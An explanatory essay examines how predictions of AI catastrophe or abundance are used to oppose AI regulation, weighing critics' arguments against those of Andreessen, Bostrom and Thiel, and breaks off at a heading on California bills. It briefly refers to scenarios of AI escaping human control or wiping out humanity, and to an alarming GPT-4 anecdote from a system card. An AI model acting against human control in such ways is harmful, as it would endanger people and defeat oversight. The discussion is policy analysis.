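# Stories of AI catastrophe and abundance as arguments against regulation, and the case critics make against them

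## How predictions about AI are used against regulation, and what critics object to

Arguments over whether to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on predictions. Companies, investors and officials who oppose a rule may say that it would delay AI's cures for diseases, give China the lead if American firms had to comply, or make regulators a danger to liberty. Critics, many of them academics who study technology and society, answer that such predictions shield companies' current practices from the law. They want lawmakers to start with documented harms, such as wrongful arrests, discriminatory decisions and workers managed by software. The dispute grew quickly after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and it has since taken place in state legislatures, the US Congress and the European Union.

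Two kinds of prediction recur: catastrophe narratives, in which AI, or losing control of it, does civilisation-scale harm, and abundance narratives, in which AI ends scarcity, disease or the need to work. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes a strong example of an abundance narrative from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who foresaw "an era of radical abundance, a kind of golden era", with cures for terrible diseases, new sources of energy and eventually travel to the stars. Both narratives usually centre on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, or on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Either kind of narrative may turn out to be a good forecast.

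Deregulation here means repealing, blocking, delaying, weakening or overriding rules. The definition includes rules not yet in force because much of the law in dispute has never taken effect. Examples include a governor vetoing a bill, a parliament postponing a legal duty by a year, and Congress passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject (preemption).

Many of the people who warn of catastrophe want more law, and many opponents of regulation think the warnings are nonsense. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the most established organisation warning about superintelligence, wants an international halt. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in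 Artificial General Intelligence*, counts the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel among those who oppose AI regulation or doubt its value. A story of catastrophe or abundance therefore becomes an argument for deregulation only when someone adds a further premise.

### From a prediction to "do not regulate"

At least five such premises are in circulation:

- Benefits delayed, or the opportunity-cost argument: a rule is harmful because it postpones large future gains. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives".
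- A rival wins, or the race argument: a rule is dangerous because a competitor, usually China, would pull ahead. President Trump's January 2025 order on "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" treats AI development as a strategic race, as Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, point out.
- Wait for the real danger, or the deferral argument: law should wait for future systems or better science, and voluntary measures will do for the systems in use now. The former British government adviser Geoff Mulgan sees this pattern in the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which launched an institute to test advanced models. Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, says that companies nearly always offer such work in place of legislation.
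- Only the builders can manage it: the danger is so technical that the companies must be free to work on it. Vallor (2023), in *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor*, told a US Senate committee that AI leaders were warning that regulation, demands for transparency or more liability would slow their efforts to get ahead of existential risks.
- Regulation is itself the danger: an authority strong enough to control AI would be worse than AI. Thiel's warnings about tyranny are the best-known case.

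The race and deferral arguments do not fit together very well. The race argument is strongest if AGI is close, since a lead of a few months might then matter a great deal, whereas the deferral argument is strongest if AGI is far off. Belsunces Gonçalves finds the same tension in how AI executives talk about dates, with AGI described as imminent when the subject is investment and as distant and uncertain when the subject is accountability. A company that used both arguments in the same month should explain the inconsistency. But different people often make the two arguments, and inconsistency across an industry does not prove that any one member is acting in bad faith.

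None of the five arguments is silly. If a rule would delay a cure by two years, people would die waiting, and a regulator should count those deaths. The difficulty is estimating how long the delay would be, how likely the cure is, and who would be hurt in the meantime. Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, compared AI's promised benefits with its harms as of November 2023. In 2015, many people predicted that IBM's Watson would soon outperform doctors, but within a few years it was a commercial and scientific failure. The harms, she said, had "suffered no delay in arriving": false arrests, lost jobs, and families wrongly broken up after automated decisions. The benefits may weigh more in later years, but it would still make sense to check the track record as she did, because the opportunity-cost argument usually rests on forecasts.

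### Three manifestos compared

In a small 2025 study, Oldenburg and Papyshev examined how closely people's predictions about AI match the policies they want. They took one programmatic text from each of three camps. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) represents those who fear extinction, and Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) represents accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. For critics of present harms, they chose the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR (2022), which wants research to answer to marginalised communities. They compared the texts on four points: the future society each pictures; its winners, losers and values; the role it gives to science and technology; and how much room it leaves for human choice.

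MIRI expects a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours to disempower humanity or wipe it out, and it asks for global coordination and an "off switch" that would let governments halt development. Andreessen expects intelligence, energy and abundance to reinforce one another until scarcity ends. He portrays builders as producing progress and regulators as obstructing it. DAIR, which makes no forecast of either kind, wants the people affected by a technology to help design it and to be able to refuse it.

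Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts share a kind of fatalism. Each presents the future as fixed unless the world adopts its author's preferred remedy, which narrows the range of policies that seem worth discussing. For deregulation, the more telling result is that only the optimistic text argues against regulation, while the text that predicts extinction proposes the most drastic law.

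Three documents are enough to show that these positions exist and how the ideas in each fit together, but not how common the positions are. The choice of manifestos probably also skews the finding about fatalism, since people tend to write manifestos to say that everything depends on acting now. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot. They also find similar assumptions in government policy, such as President Biden's 2023 executive order, which imposed duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Their evidence for this connection is the resemblance between the ideas, and they say they do not know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other channel. They leave that question to future interviews.

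### The critics' case, step by step

Taken together, critics argue roughly that people with a financial stake in AI describe a future so momentous that ordinary concerns look small beside it. Nobody can check the description yet, but listeners start to treat that future as certain and the people building the technology as the only ones who understand it. A rule about hiring software or workplace surveillance then seems petty, or an obstacle to something much more important. The rule fails, or passes without serious enforcement, and the companies carry on as before.

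AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes AGI as having become "the argument to end all other arguments". Belsunces Gonçalves tries to explain why nobody puts the promise of AGI to the test. Ordinary hype about a product rises for a year or two and then meets disappointment. What he calls deep hype places the promise in an undefined long-term future, so investors and legislators never reach a date when they could say it had failed. He lists nine uncertainties that sustain this hype, beginning with what AGI means and what it would be for. The meaning can be so loose that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a financial definition, profits of at least $100 billion. OpenAI still raised up to $40 billion in a single round in April 2025. Belsunces Gonçalves's paper is a work of theory built on selected statements by AI leaders, and it gives good reasons why such promises attract capital.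 It offers much less evidence that they affect laws, since it does not follow any bill from a promise to a vote.

Critics emphasize different links in this chain. Their versions are worth considering separately because evidence against one may not refute the others.

### Distraction from present harm

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that debating whether a future AGI might eliminate humanity distracts people from present harms. His examples are the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates and the content moderators who view child abuse and violence all day so that AI systems can learn to filter it. Attention and legislative effort are limited, he says, and future risks get most of both. He cites Biden's order, which put its most forceful duties on large models above a computing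 threshold, and Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, whose mandate centred on extreme risks.

O'Sullivan's examples prove less than he wants, because they show governments regulating AI or preparing to. He acknowledges that Biden's order also dealt with civil rights, labour and discrimination, and that the EU's AI Act attempts to regulate present harms. The examples may show odd priorities, but showing distraction in the strict sense would require a rule against a present harm that was set aside because legislators were busy with extinction. The claim is also about the psychology of the public, but experiments by researchers in Zurich found no such effect there.

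Mueller (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, bases the charge of distraction on a mistake about the technology. His subtitle calls AGI "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance", so his argument would be weakened if AGI turned out to be real. O'Sullivan's would not, since he is concerned with who gets to decide and says his point does not depend on whether superintelligence arrives.

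Much of this comes from earlier work by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. In 2024 they used the name TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism (the wish to surpass human biology through technology), effective altruism, and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions). According to the summary in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026), people who hold these views see AGI as both inevitable and a threat to human existence, so the work of making it safe never ends. This account of where the catastrophe narrative comes from may be right and still leave open whether the danger is real.

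### Inflated capability

Another objection is that frightening stories about AI serve as advertising. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) examines an alarming anecdote about GPT-4, retold by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others, that came from OpenAI's own system card, a document in which a company describes a model's training and failures. The card omitted the human prompts and interventions that had helped produce the episode. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, and Quanta suggests that a company might make its product sound scarier than it is because awe helps sell it. The Nation makes a similar case about regulation. It asks why, if AI is so dangerous, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, threatened to leave the European Union over its rules while proposing a system that would protect companies already at the top.

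That is a fair question to put to Altman, but as a general argument this version depends on what AI can do, which keeps changing. The AI Now Institute relied on an early-2025 survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That survey is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026, which can do much that the respondents had no chance to assess. Critics' arguments will last longer if they grant the capability and ask who controls it.

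### A monopoly of expertise

Vallor made this kind of argument in her Senate testimony. She said that in 2022 and 2023, several AI companies cut or closed the teams that worked on the ethics of their existing products. Some of them then rebranded the effort as "AI safety" and sought public and philanthropic money to study the unknown risks of future frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. She described the companies as offering protection from extinction in return for freedom from accountability. In response, she quoted John Locke's remark about absolute monarchs, that people guard themselves against polecats and foxes yet "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". O'Sullivan similarly describes AI executives as "reluctant guardians" of humanity, a role that conveniently requires enormous capital and very little regulation.

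AI Now Institute adds that predictions of imminent AGI weaken the standing of people who know firsthand what AI does. Nurses know how an AI tool affects patient care, and parents know how facial recognition affects a classroom. But if AGI will soon remake medicine and education, their knowledge seems outdated, and engineers are treated as the experts on everything.

Vallor's argument is harder to dismiss than most for two reasons. First, she blames legislatures for neglecting their job rather than treating the companies as villains. If a dog chases a child on a bicycle, she said, the blame belongs to the owner who failed to leash it. Second, she considers many claims of extinction risk wildly exaggerated, but her argument does not depend on that. Even someone at MIRI could agree that if AI is a grave threat to humanity, accepting that nobody can govern it is the worst possible response.

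### Inevitability

The remaining version is the belief that AGI is coming whatever anyone does. AI Now Institute sums up the attitude as "If one company doesn't achieve it, another will." This belief gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI already in use. O'Sullivan notes that since the middle of the last century, forecasters have been placing human-level AI about five to twenty years away. He thinks this range is convenient because it is near enough to justify huge investment now but far enough away to put off any reckoning.

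The dated forecasts that Belsunces Gonçalves collects do not simply keep moving further into the future. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was an even chance of AGI by 2028. In 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said it could come as early as 2026, or much later, and in 2025 Hassabis spoke of 2030. Legg's date has not slipped in fifteen years, and it is now close. Forecasts like these may well be wrong, but unlike promises about colonising the galaxy, anyone can check them when their dates arrive. That is a difficulty both for O'Sullivan's moving window and for the idea that deep hype can never meet a deadline.

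The inevitability charge does hold against the step from "AI will become very capable" to "law cannot shape how". Vallor's counter-example is the steamboat, whose boilers exploded in ways experts could often neither predict nor explain. The US federal government began regulating steamboats in 1838 anyway, got its first rules partly wrong, and revised them over decades until travel became safe. If effective rules take that long to develop, uncertainty about a technology is a reason to start regulating it.

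### Decoys, and a playbook of seven moves

Vertesi and colleagues take the critique furthest and apply it to other critics as well. They use the word "decoy" for any debate or activity that holds attention on AI as a technology while financiers and large companies assemble money, chips, data centres and political connections out of view. Three of their five decoys are debates, over what AI really is (the ontological decoy), when its promised future will come (inevitability) and which jobs it will disrupt (disruption). The fourth is work on making models safe or preventing extinction while the companies keep growing (safety). The fifth is the regulatory decoy, which they illustrate with Altman's request to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 for a new agency that would license AI developers. They compare this with railway tycoons helping to write laws that suited them, rather than taking it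 as respect for public authority. As further evidence, they point out that Altman echoed Biden's order on safe AI and later aligned himself with Trump's order on removing barriers.

This theory offers an answer to the complication about catastrophe and law by treating the request for regulation as a tactic. That is plausible for a chief executive whose company would hold one of the licences, but it does not work for MIRI, which has no frontier model to protect and wants the companies stopped. It is also hard to say what conduct would count against the theory, since companies are said to serve their own interests both when they oppose regulation and when they ask for it. Vertesi and colleagues do not resolve this problem. They call harms such as chatbot-assisted suicide and biased algorithms reprehensible, but argue that even attention to these harms ends up helping the industry. This makes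 their argument awkward to rely on for a reader who, like O'Sullivan and Vallor, wants law to deal with documented harms first. Vertesi and colleagues would prefer stronger antitrust enforcement and higher taxes on capital gains.

Mulgan's list is cruder and easier to test, because it describes what companies do. He says they distract by funding ethics centres and safety research that stand in for law. They amplify, with periodic statements about existential risk, and mystify, as when Altman spoke of a "magic intelligence in the sky". They feint by calling for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private. They also co-opt by placing their own people in key positions, threaten to take their investment elsewhere, and block any public institution strong enough to challenge them.

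Only some of these moves involve a prediction, namely amplifying, mystifying and threatening that a country will fall behind. A bank or a tobacco company could also co-opt officials and block institutions, since neither requires a prediction. Mulgan puts the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington at around 3,500, and the industry's federal lobbying budget at more than $40 million for the first half of 2026. With that much lobbying, a bill can fail after a speech about cures for cancer even if the speech had little effect. Mulgan also says that the playbook failed in some places. The EU passed its AI Act, and China kept adding laws throughout the decade while its companies built competitive models, which he takes as evidence against the idea that a country must choose between frontier technology and regulation.

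The charge that stories about the future shield companies from law has to be tested on particular cases by asking four questions. Did the speaker predict catastrophe, abundance, a rival's victory or a tyranny? Which rule did the speaker use that prediction to oppose? General optimism is different from a letter against a named clause. Did the argument affect the outcome, or did legislators have other sufficient reasons? And what evidence was there for or against the prediction at the time? A forecast that looked reckless in 2023 may look reasonable in 2026, or the reverse, but the people who made it and the legislators who voted on it had only the evidence available then.

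## Two investors' arguments: Andreessen on lives lost to delay, Thiel on regulation as the road to tyranny

Marc Andreessen opposes strict regulation of AI because he thinks it would delay cures and abundance. Peter Thiel opposes it because he fears that people frightened of AI and other dangers will build a world government that nobody can escape.

### Andreessen's case against slowing down

Andreessen developed an early web browser before he became a venture capitalist, and his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests in AI companies. He said on a podcast that he wrote his June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). In the essay he foresaw a patient AI tutor for every child, the end of all diseases and interstellar travel. His October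 sequel, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), was angrier, and blamed a "demoralization campaign" against technology on ideas such as sustainability, tech ethics and the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until someone shows it is safe.

When the manifesto appeared, Andreessen had the ear of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and was about to attend Schumer's expert forum on AI, as Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported. So he had access to people who write laws, although neither essay opposes a particular bill. His claim that slowing AI costs lives needs five premises, and he leaves some of them unstated:

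1. AI can prevent many deaths. His examples are car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, besides the diseases that AI will help to cure.
2. The sooner people develop AI, the sooner it will prevent those deaths.
3. Regulation slows this development down.
4. Some people will therefore die during the delay who would otherwise have lived.
5. Regulation does not prevent a comparable number of deaths.

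If all five are true, regulation kills more people than it saves. The manifesto covers the first four in a few lines but barely addresses the fifth. Andreessen defends that one in his June essay, where he calls the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a "category error". He says that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

This is a weak argument for a premise on which so much depends, because a program can do great damage in pursuit of a task without being alive or wanting anything in the human sense. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the June essay, pointed out that Andreessen also changes his description of AI to suit his purpose. At the start, the AI tutor has infinite compassion, but a few pages later AI is only code. Jacobs himself sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he objects that Andreessen answers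 the people who do see one by calling them a cult.

In the manifesto, Andreessen says that preventable deaths caused by holding AI back are "a form of murder", a claim that depends on a moral premise as well as factual ones. Most people would blame a factory whose fumes gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. A defender of Andreessen could reply that a regulator is more like someone who holds back a surgeon by force, and that is partly right. But the surgeon already knows how to operate, while an AI company may only hope to find a treatment and may injure other people on the way. In any case, a regulator can take lives lost to delay into account without deciding who is to blame for them.

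### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen's account of who gains from regulation is better than his account of the danger. He borrows it from economists who studied Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely thought drink was ruining society. Bootleggers made fortunes because it closed down their legal competitors. In AI, he says, the Baptists are people who truly believe in the danger, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if the government approved a few AI vendors and shut out start-ups and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. He says the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks grew much larger afterward.

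The banks' growth after Dodd-Frank does not show that the law caused it, and Andreessen does not say how large they would have become without it. Still, the theory is a sensible warning about licensing, which Sam Altman had proposed to the Senate weeks before. It is a weak objection to a rule that exempts small developers, or to one that binds employers and police forces when they use AI. Andreessen also stretches the theory by counting AI safety researchers and ethicists as bootleggers because universities and think tanks pay them. By that test, almost anyone with a job in the field, including the people he funds, is suspect.

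Andreessen accepts that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will use AI, and he wants the police to enforce the existing laws against hacking, theft and terrorism. If someone finds a new bad use, he says, "we ban that use". Many critics of the industry also want to start from existing law and actual uses. They disagree with him about how much harm is already happening, and about whether the companies that build the models should have duties of their own.

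### What a year's delay costs

The opportunity-cost argument can be put into numbers, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a rule that delayed this by one year would lead to 6 million preventable deaths.

Suppose the same rule also lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in a thousand. With 8 billion people alive, that would save an expected 8 million lives (8 billion multiplied by 0.001), 2 million more than the delay would lose. If AI could prevent half of all deaths instead of a tenth, the delay would lose 30 million lives, and the rule would cause a net loss of 22 million. The table shows the rule's net effect, in millions of lives, for nine combinations of these two assumptions, each with a one-year delay.

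| Share of deaths AI could prevent | Rule cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points | Rule cuts it by 0.1 points | Rule cuts it by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.2 | +7.4 | +79.4 |
| 10% | −5.2 | +2.0 | +74.0 |
| 50% | −29.2 | −22.0 | +50.0 |

In the top-left entry, for example, the rule saves 0.8 million lives and costs 0.6 million, which leaves a net gain of 0.2 million.

A rule is worth its delay if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points times the share of deaths AI could prevent times the delay in years. If AI could prevent a tenth of deaths and the rule delays it by a year, the threshold is 0.075 percentage points, or about one in 1,300. Nobody can estimate either the benefit or the risk that precisely. Anyone who puts the risk at zero will conclude, as Andreessen does, that the delay is not worth it. His argument therefore relies on his comparison of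 AI to a toaster, which he uses to dismiss the risk.

Counting years of life instead of lives changes the result again, because many of the people who die in a given year are old. If preventing a death adds ten years of life on average, while a catastrophe would take forty years from everyone, the break-even risk falls to about one in 5,300. If AI could halt ageing, the break-even risk would be far higher. The calculation also leaves out future generations, whose loss would make a catastrophe far worse.

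### Bostrom's careful version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a well-known 2014 book on the dangers of superintelligence, has worked through the problem in much more detail. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks which launch date would be best for people alive now. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have risky surgery. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is in no danger. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most such deaths in the future.

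His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. He assumes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

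This figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would put the limit at 33 per cent. Few people would accept even that risk from a new drug, although a dying patient might.

Bostrom then allows for waiting. Safety research reduces the risk each year, but people go on dying in the meantime. In the basic version, the best delay is

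t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Suppose that safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year. Then the formula recommends launching at once if the risk starts at 5 per cent, waiting about eight months if it starts at 20 per cent, and waiting a little over nine years if it starts at 50 per cent. Very slow safety progress usually favours an early launch too, because there is little to gain by waiting.

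In a later model, Bostrom splits the wait into two stages. Until someone has an AGI, researchers can only study weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test the AGI itself and use it in their work, so he expects safety to improve very quickly for some weeks or months and then more slowly. A short pause at that stage therefore adds much more safety than the same pause earlier. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", whereas Andreessen objects to "any deceleration".

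Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". It covers only the interests of existing people, and according to a preface to the online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, other important factors would have to be considered before anyone could say which timeline is best overall. The largest omission is probably the value of humanity's survival, which many people care about for reasons other than their own life expectancy. Bostrom also accepts that if effective anti-ageing treatments came from another source, it could make sense to wait as long as fifty years, but he does not estimate how likely such treatments are.

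He does list many ways a pause could backfire. A badly written law might add paperwork without reducing the danger. Work might move to less scrupulous countries or into the military, and a temporary halt might become permanent. These are useful objections to a moratorium, but they apply much less to a rule that requires a company to report accidents, since such a rule need not delay anything by a year.

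### Whether the rule delays the cure

The premise that opponents of a rule most often skip is that regulation slows the benefit down. When the manifesto came out, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. A law on hiring software does not delay a cancer drug, but a ban on training larger models might, because researchers could use those models to find new drugs. Andreessen's argument is strongest against a rule that would keep safe self-driving cars off the road, because that would lead quite directly to deaths.

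Even in medicine, finding a drug is only the first part of the work. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is the large trial that normally comes before a company asks for approval. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

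Long trials weaken Andreessen's argument if drugs have to queue for them. If every drug goes straight from discovery into testing, a year's delay in discovering it delays its release by a year, however long the tests take. But if promising drugs have to wait for money, patients and hospitals, then discovering more of them sooner mostly lengthens the queue, and a delay in AI causes fewer deaths. Where trials are the bottleneck, someone who wants to save lives quickly should look first at how to run them faster. That might well mean changing drug regulation, so the opportunity-cost argument may be stronger against those rules than against AI law. Bostrom similarly doubts that systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments need extensive trials and then have to reach people around the world.

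In a 2025 review of the industry's promises, the AI Now Institute judged that companies had overstated benefits such as cancer cures and rapid growth and had not proved them. Rentosertib does not overturn that judgement yet, but its trial is much better evidence than a manifesto because it will show whether the drug works. The drug also reached Phase 3 with drug regulators in place and the number of AI laws growing.

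### Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist

Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, gave four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025 about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rises to power before the end of the world. Recordings leaked. The Nerd Reich checked transcripts against the audio for *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, and Reuters, The Guardian and The Washington Post also confirmed them. Thiel then developed the idea in essays with Sam Wolfe. The first, First Things' *Voyages to the End of the World*, considers, through writers from Francis Bacon to the manga artist Eiichiro Oda, whether science will summon or suppress the Antichrist. Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026, and the second essay followed in July.

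Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel in Rome* explains that Thiel thinks progress has slowed and takes this as a sign that something is holding it back. He also argues that because dangers such as nuclear war, climate change and AI cross borders, frightened people will want an authority that does too. Thiel told his audience that the Antichrist "will come to power by talking about Armageddon non-stop", and he cited a biblical warning about those who promise "peace and safety". Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, the most detailed account of the recordings, reports that Thiel expects the Antichrist to come to power through a new Leviathan, the all-powerful state that Thomas Hobbes described in 1651.

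Thiel says that in this century the Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He calls Bostrom, the climate activist Greta Thunberg and MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky "legionnaires of the Antichrist" because they argue for world government to stop science. According to *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Thiel sees them as naive people who unknowingly help to build institutions that a tyrant could later take over.

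Without the theology, this is a respectable argument. Governments do gain powers in emergencies and often keep them. A state that could stop dangerous research everywhere would need to watch many people, and dissenters would have no other country to flee to. Thiel's existing examples are tax treaties, sanctions and SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks settle international payments. The ability to cut a person off from banking is a real form of power, even if it is hard to sympathize with a billionaire who complains that hiding money has become difficult.

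Andreessen made a similar point in his June essay, saying that stopping the spread of AI would take a world government that monitored every computer. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom lists the same danger among the ways a pause could go wrong. He writes that an apparatus strong enough to enforce a halt might push the future in a totalitarian direction, and that enforcing an international ban might eventually lead to a global totalitarian system. On the evidence of that paper, Bostrom is an odd choice for Thiel to call a legionnaire.

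Thiel's argument gets weaker the further a regulation falls short of a global ban. Countries cooperate on air safety and on protecting the ozone layer without having formed a world state. A treaty among governments is far from a single government, and a state law that makes a company publish its safety tests is even further. Thiel would need to explain why such a law leads to tyranny when thousands of other regulations have not.

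### Sympathetic readers and critics

Reason calls Thiel's lectures "surprisingly libertarian". He refuses to give a formula for defeating the Antichrist and tells his listeners to think for themselves. He also distrusts any fusion of church and state, and hopes that Vice President J.D. Vance, whose career he has supported, will quarrel with the pope more often. But Reason notes that he praises the CIA of the 1960s to 1980s as a "rogue thing", which is hard to reconcile with a fear of unaccountable power.

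In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale, Thiel's colleague and friend for almost twenty-five years, defends using old religious models to think about new problems. Mulgrave (2026), in the Catholic Herald's *Peter Thiel’s katechon theology*, reads Thiel as saying that technological progress is the enemy of tyranny. Thiel thinks the United States could be either the *katechon* (from the Greek for "restrainer"), meaning whatever holds the Antichrist back, or the Antichrist's own base. WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist* adds that secular people have apocalyptic fears too, but express them in other language.

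Thiel also draws on a Catholic tradition. His model is a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a charming humanitarian who offers the world peace. Pope Benedict XVI took the subject seriously enough to ask Cardinal Giacomo Biffi, who was known for speaking about the Antichrist, to lead the Vatican's Lenten meditations in 2007, according to Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026).

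Many Catholics were unimpressed. According to the National Catholic Reporter, the Rome lectures were reportedly going to take place at the university where Pope Leo XIV wrote his thesis, until the Italian press reported the plan. The Catholic universities first associated with the event later denied any official involvement. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest who has advised the Vatican on technology, called Thiel a heretic in an essay that Patheos' *Peter Thiel’s Political & Theological Vision* (2026) summarises. Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) objects that Thiel misunderstands Benedict. In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the theologian Douglas Farrow objects that Thiel is wrong to say nobody else is talking about the Antichrist.

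In May 2026 Pope Leo published *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on church teaching) that argues forcefully for guardrails on AI. He presented it beside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some critics thought this gave the company the Vatican's approval. Lichtenberg cites reports that Thiel now thinks the pope is unwittingly helping the Antichrist by being open to regulation.

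The most important objection for policy, which does not depend on theology, is that Thiel's Antichrist could be "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress", as an Italian Catholic article described by Fortune (2026) complains. Arc says more rudely that the Antichrist turns out to be anyone who opposes people like Thiel. Lichtenberg thinks the idea closes the debate, because nobody can discuss in good faith whether a rule is well designed if the people proposing it serve the Antichrist. Good conduct also counts against a regulator, because Solovyov's villain is attractive and speaks of peace. A modest, popular regulator who is concerned about safety fits that description better than a brutal one does, and it is hard to see what conduct would count in the regulator's favour.

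Thiel's fear also applies to companies. The columnist Ross Douthat suggested to him that the Antichrist might use the surveillance technology that Palantir supplies. If Thiel worries that someone will seize powerful surveillance tools, limits on surveillance software should be among the first rules he supports.

### A promise and a threat

By Andreessen's reasoning, the number of lives lost depends on how long a rule delays AI. A delay of a week would cause about a fiftieth as many deaths as a delay of a year, and a large enough reduction in risk would justify either. Andreessen does not weigh deaths against risk in this way, but anyone who accepts his premises could do so and use the result to improve the rule. For instance, exempting medical research would address much of his objection.

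Thiel's argument, by contrast, is precautionary, with government in the place of the dangerous technology. He thinks a world state would be permanent and leave nowhere to escape to, so even a small step towards it seems to him too dangerous, whatever good it does in the meantime. Yudkowsky could make the case for banning superintelligence in almost the same words, since both arguments call for stopping early to prevent a loss that could never be undone. Andreessen counts the Precautionary Principle among his enemies, yet the threat of tyranny gets much of its force from that principle.

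A reader who finds irreversible dangers decisive therefore has to weigh the danger of an AI catastrophe against that of a world state. Thiel gives reasons to fear the first steps towards a world state, but the available accounts of his lectures don't estimate how likely one is, or how much a particular AI law would make it more likely. Without those estimates, his argument supports watching how governments enforce their rules and building in courts, expiry dates and limits on surveillance, but it doesn't support having no rules.

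### What the investors stand to gain

Both men have money at stake. Andreessen ends his June essay by saying that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can. Fortune (2023) noted at the time that AI was central to many of the start-ups he invests in. His firm has since helped to fund election groups that oppose strict AI rules. It also reissued a podcast episode about the manifesto in January 2026, so he does not seem to want the text forgotten. Thiel was the first outside investor in Facebook and an early backer of dozens of AI companies, and Lichtenberg argues that Palantir's business depends on light oversight of surveillance.

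None of this shows that either man is insincere. Thiel has argued against the regulatory state for thirty years on political and economic grounds, and Lichtenberg accepts that the theology is serious. But Thiel's history suggests that the Antichrist argument is not what persuaded him, since he held the conclusion long before he made that argument in public. Blocking licensing, as Andreessen wants, would protect the start-ups in his portfolio from larger rivals, but it would also protect competition, which benefits people who own no shares.

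Andreessen wrote of his own opponents that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", and the same standard should apply to him. His investments are a good reason to check his claim that regulation prevents no comparable loss of life, by looking at what AI systems can do and what a given rule would change.

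## California's frontier AI bills: a law against catastrophe, opposed as speculative

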